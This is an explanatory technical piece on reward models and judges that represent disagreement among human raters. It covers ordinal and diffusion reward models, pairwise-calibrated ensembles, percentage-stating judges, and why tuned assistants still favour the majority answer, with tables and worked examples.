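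A normal distribution has one peak, so it can't represent an audience that either loves or hates an answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each rating on a fixed scale its own probability, which allows several peaks. The share of people who prefer A to B is then the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. Bradley–Terry is the special case where opinions follow a Gumbel distribution of fixed shape. Many pairs of rating distributions produce the same preference share, such as 70%, so this method too uses extra labels, which mark answers as good, normal or bad.

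*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) also drops the fixed scale. A frozen language model turns the prompt and answer into a vector. Guided by that vector, a small network then turns random noise into a set of scores in ten denoising steps. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 different sets of scores, whose spread is the predicted distribution.

They tested the predictions on HelpSteer2 answers that several people had rated from 0 to 4. They compared the predictions with a baseline that predicts the dataset's overall distribution of ratings for every answer. Lower numbers are better.

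| Rating | Distance | Diffusion model | Same prediction for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Wasserstein | 0.804 | 1.030 |
| | Jensen–Shannon | 0.215 | 0.231 |
| | Total variation | 0.454 | 0.506 |
| Correctness | Wasserstein | 0.846 | 1.019 |
| | Jensen–Shannon | 0.251 | 0.224 |
| | Total variation | 0.503 | 0.497 |

The model beat the baseline on all three measures for helpfulness but on only one for correctness. The distances are large partly because each answer had only a few ratings. Wang and colleagues also analyzed MultiPref, where annotators preferred different responses in 46% of pairs, but only to document human disagreement. They didn't test the model's distributions on it.

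The model's predictions had several peaks for 37.6% of the answers whose helpfulness ratings were within one point of each other, and for 55.5% of the answers whose raters disagreed by more than that. Raters disagreed this much on 43% of all answers, so seeing several peaks raises the chance of such disagreement only from 43% to 53%.

Some of the predicted spread must come from the model's own uncertainty. When Wang and colleagues excluded the 30% of mathematics problems on which the scores overlapped most, the share on which the model selected a correct solution rose from 50.8% to 57.0%. Whether a solution is correct doesn't depend on people's tastes, so the overlap on these problems was a sign of the model's uncertainty.

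All of these models are also limited because they describe the ratings of each answer separately and treat them as independent. Suppose half of the raters are generous and give A a 4 and B a 3, while the other half are strict and give A a 1 and B a 0. Every rater prefers A, but a rating drawn at random for A exceeds an independent rating drawn for B only 75% of the time. A model with both distributions exactly right would therefore still predict that 75% of raters prefer A, instead of 100%.

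### Pairwise calibration

Halpern and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping each point of view whole. They use an ensemble, a set of k reward functions with weights that sum to one. Each function casts its full weight for the answer it scores higher, and the predicted share is the total weight on that side:

p̂(A over B) = Σ α_j, over the functions j with r_j(A) > r_j(B)

An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (p̂ − p)² over pairs of responses is at most ε, where p is the true share of annotators who prefer the first response and p̂ is the ensemble's estimate of that share. This amounts to distributional alignment on pairs, which is stricter than ordinary calibration.

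Here is an ensemble of three functions for three answers:

| Function | Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 30% | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 20% | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Functions 1 and 3 rank A above B, so the ensemble predicts that 70% of people prefer A to B. It also predicts that 80% prefer B to C and 50% prefer A to C. No Bradley–Terry model can produce all three predictions, because one that matched the first two would predict that about 90% prefer A to C. If people divide 60/40 between A and C and the other two predictions are exact, the average squared error over the three pairs is 0.01/3, so the ensemble is 0.0033-pairwise calibrated.

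An ensemble with one function per annotator would be perfect but impractical. Halpern and colleagues prove that k = ⌈1/(4ε)⌉ functions are enough to keep the mean squared error within ε. The proof draws k annotators at random and uses their preferences as the ensemble. If a share p of all annotators prefer one answer in a pair, the share among the k drawn has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The average squared error over all draws is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one draw must do that well. Twenty-five functions are enough for a typical error of 10 percentage points (ε = 0.01), and 100 are enough for 5 points. The number doesn't depend on how many annotators or answers there are.

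The proof shows that a small ensemble exists but not how to find it from vote shares. Finding an exact fit is hard even in the simplest case, with a single prompt and every share known precisely. For m answers, some ensemble of at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions fits exactly, or 46 for ten answers. But a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one would also solve the minimum feedback arc set problem, which is to order items so that the order contradicts as few given pairwise rankings as possible. That problem is NP-hard, so no such algorithm exists unless P equals NP.

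A third theorem limits the weight of extreme functions, which disagree with annotators much more often than the best possible function does. It is of little use when annotators are divided. On MultiPref, the average majority was 63%, so even the best function disagrees with a random annotator at least 37% of the time. No function can disagree three times as often, since that would exceed 100%, and the theorem's limit is weak for smaller multiples.

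In practice Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one function at a time. They train the first, a reward model, on soft labels with squared error. They then compute the residual p − p̂ for each pair, train the next reward model to fit the residuals, and readjust all the weights. Suppose the first function scores A higher on a pair that people split 70/30. The ensemble predicts 100%, so the residual is −0.3. If the data list the two answers in random order, the next function's target is in effect 0.5 plus the residual, or 0.2, which trains it to score B higher. On a pair where everyone prefers A and the ensemble predicts 100%, the residual is zero and the target is 0.5, which favours neither answer.

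One study trained ensembles of eight functions, each from Llama 3 8B, on four datasets. On new prompts, ensembles of just two to four functions had lower squared error than any single function could achieve by giving all its weight to one answer. The gains faded after about six functions.

That benchmark is easy to beat on divided data. It is the error of a single function that always votes with the majority, which is (1 − p)² on a pair with majority share p. Always predicting 50% has an error of (p − 0.5)². On average, the first error exceeds the second by 0.75 minus the average majority share. With MultiPref's average of 63%, always predicting 50% would beat the benchmark by 0.12. On HelpSteer2 (74%) and PersonalLLM (76%, with votes from reward models instead of people), the two are about equal. The benchmark is demanding only on the Reddit summaries (84%). A single Bradley–Terry model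 could also beat it, since the model can predict probabilities such as 70% instead of only 0% or 100%. The experiments therefore don't show that ensembles predict votes better than one reward model with soft labels.

The main advantage of an ensemble is that each function represents a consistent point of view, which a developer can use to train a separate assistant. The functions ranked answers differently, but the differences were modest in the published examples. When the question was whether the Bible is based on facts, the answers that five functions ranked highest were all cautious and differed mainly in length and emphasis.

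The functions also need not correspond to actual groups of people. Suppose half of the annotators prefer coffee to tea, and on another prompt half prefer short answers to long ones. The coffee drinkers may prefer short answers or long ones, or the two preferences may be unrelated. In each case, the votes split 50/50 on both prompts. Without annotator identifiers, the votes don't show which choices came from the same person, so infinitely many mixtures of people fit the same shares, and training arrives at one of them for reasons unrelated to who the annotators were.

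### Judges that state a percentage

A judge can express disagreement more directly, by writing down the percentage of people who would prefer one answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to do this in two ways, with the same total of 50,000 votes. For dense labels, they took 5,000 pairs with ten votes each and used supervised tuning to teach the judge to write the observed fraction. For sparse labels, they took 50,000 pairs with one vote each and used reinforcement learning. If the judge writes p as the chance that B is better, it earns

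1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the annotator chose B and 0 otherwise. An output without a readable number earns nothing. This is a Brier score turned into a reward, so the best policy is to write the true share every time.

The table compares the trained judges with untrained ones. Order consistency is how often a judge gives the same verdict when the order of the two answers is swapped.

| Model | Method | Mean squared error | ECE | Order consistency |
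|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | Stated percentage, untrained | 0.126 | 0.118 | 73% |
| | Letter probabilities with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 80% |
| | Supervised, dense labels | 0.097 | 0.097 | 84% |
| | Reinforcement learning, sparse labels | 0.076 | 0.088 | 89% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Stated percentage, untrained | 0.182 | 0.185 | 50% |
| | Letter probabilities with temperature scaling | 0.117 | 0.153 | 65% |
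| | Supervised, dense labels | 0.114 | 0.134 | 83% |
| | Reinforcement learning, sparse labels | 0.089 | 0.102 | 90% |

Reinforcement learning with single votes gave the lowest squared error for both models. Li and colleagues attribute this to the tenfold greater variety of pairs and conclude that a fixed budget is better spent on many pairs than on many votes per pair. But the training method changed along with the data, so the experiment can't confirm this. For Gemma, rescaling the letter probabilities with a single temperature gave nearly as low a squared error and the lowest calibration error of all. Even the best judge's squared error corresponds to a typical error of about 28 percentage points.

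Order consistency improved the most. The untrained Qwen judge reversed its judgment on half of all pairs when the order changed. Part of the improvement probably came from training on every pair in both orders, with the label reversed to match, and not from learning to predict percentages.

Gemini 2.5 Flash cast all of these votes, playing a randomly chosen persona each time, so the judges learned how one model's personas divide. The check against human judgment used 1,000 pairs with three annotators each, but it measured only agreement with the majority. The Gemma judge agreed with the majority on 73% of pairs and GPT-4 on 66%. The judges' ability to predict how people split is still untested.

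### A known split and ignorance

An accurate prediction of 50% doesn't show whether people disagree with each other or are each torn. In *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) imagine two populations viewing a Van Gogh painting of a river at night. In one, half the viewers see a peaceful scene and feel content, while the other half think of a distant home and feel sad. In the other, every viewer is torn between the two feelings. A 50/50 prediction is calibrated for both populations, but learning how a particular viewer sees the painting helps predict that viewer's feeling only in the first.

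If each person answers only once, a proper scoring rule can't teach a model to distinguish between mixes of beliefs that produce the same answer frequencies, because the expected score depends only on those frequencies. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* has the model list beliefs, the share of people who hold each one, and how the holders of each would answer. Bayes' rule then divides the credit for each observed answer among the beliefs, according to how likely the person is to hold each one. Suppose 60% of people hold a belief that leads them to answer A 90% of the time and B otherwise, and the other 40% hold one that leads them to answer A 25% of the time. Someone who answers B has a 0.30/0.36, or 83%, chance of holding the second belief, so that belief gets 83% of the credit.

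Applied to a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the pooled human answers to 0.020 on American opinion questions, 0.031 on international ones and 0.010 on ratings of conversation safety. Ordinary training on the same kind of individual answers gave 0.036, 0.046 and 0.021. The method also averages several reasoned predictions for each belief, which may explain part of the difference.

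But the method's lists of beliefs are less reliable than its totals. Training uses a label for each person, such as a demographic group, and adds a small penalty for every belief on the list. If the label had no connection with who feels homesick, a single belief held by torn viewers would fit the data as well as two confident camps. The penalty would then favor the single belief even if the two camps were real. The method recovered the true groups better than its competitors did on a synthetic task where those groups were known, but this can't be checked on real questions, where they are unknown.

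A model may also predict 50% because it has not learned what people think, rather than because it has learned that they are evenly divided. Pairs with two or more votes can show which is the case. Among the pairs to which a model gives 50%, two annotators will agree half of the time if people are evenly divided on every pair, but 82% of the time if people split 90/10 on half of the pairs and 10/90 on the other half.

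### From an accurate prediction to the assistant's answers

Even if a reward model has learned a 60/40 split exactly, an assistant tuned on its scores gives the majority's answer 98% of the time when β is 0.1 and the reference model favors neither answer. The two scores differ by 0.41, but they would have to differ by only 0.04 for the assistant to split 60/40. Using a judge's percentages as rewards doesn't solve this, because under the same settings, rewards of 0.7 and 0.3 for a 70/30 split would also make the assistant give the majority's answer 98% of the time.

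Knowing the spread of opinion can even make things worse for minorities. Fang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both get better results when they select answers by a pessimistic score, which subtracts part of the predicted spread from the mean. This guards against unreliable scores, but if the spread reflects human disagreement, it also favors an answer everyone finds passable over one that some people love and others dislike.

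With an ensemble, a developer can train one assistant per reward function and choose among the assistants at random, in proportion to the functions' weights. Each assistant is as one-sided as before, but together they represent more than one view. Halpern and colleagues note that their definition assumes each assistant always favors the response its reward function scores higher, which is approximately true only when β is small.

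The mixture still doesn't reproduce the pairwise shares when there are more than two answers. In the ensemble of three functions above, each assistant gives its favorite, so users get A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. Of the replies that are A or B, 62.5% are A, although the ensemble correctly predicts that 70% of people prefer A to B.
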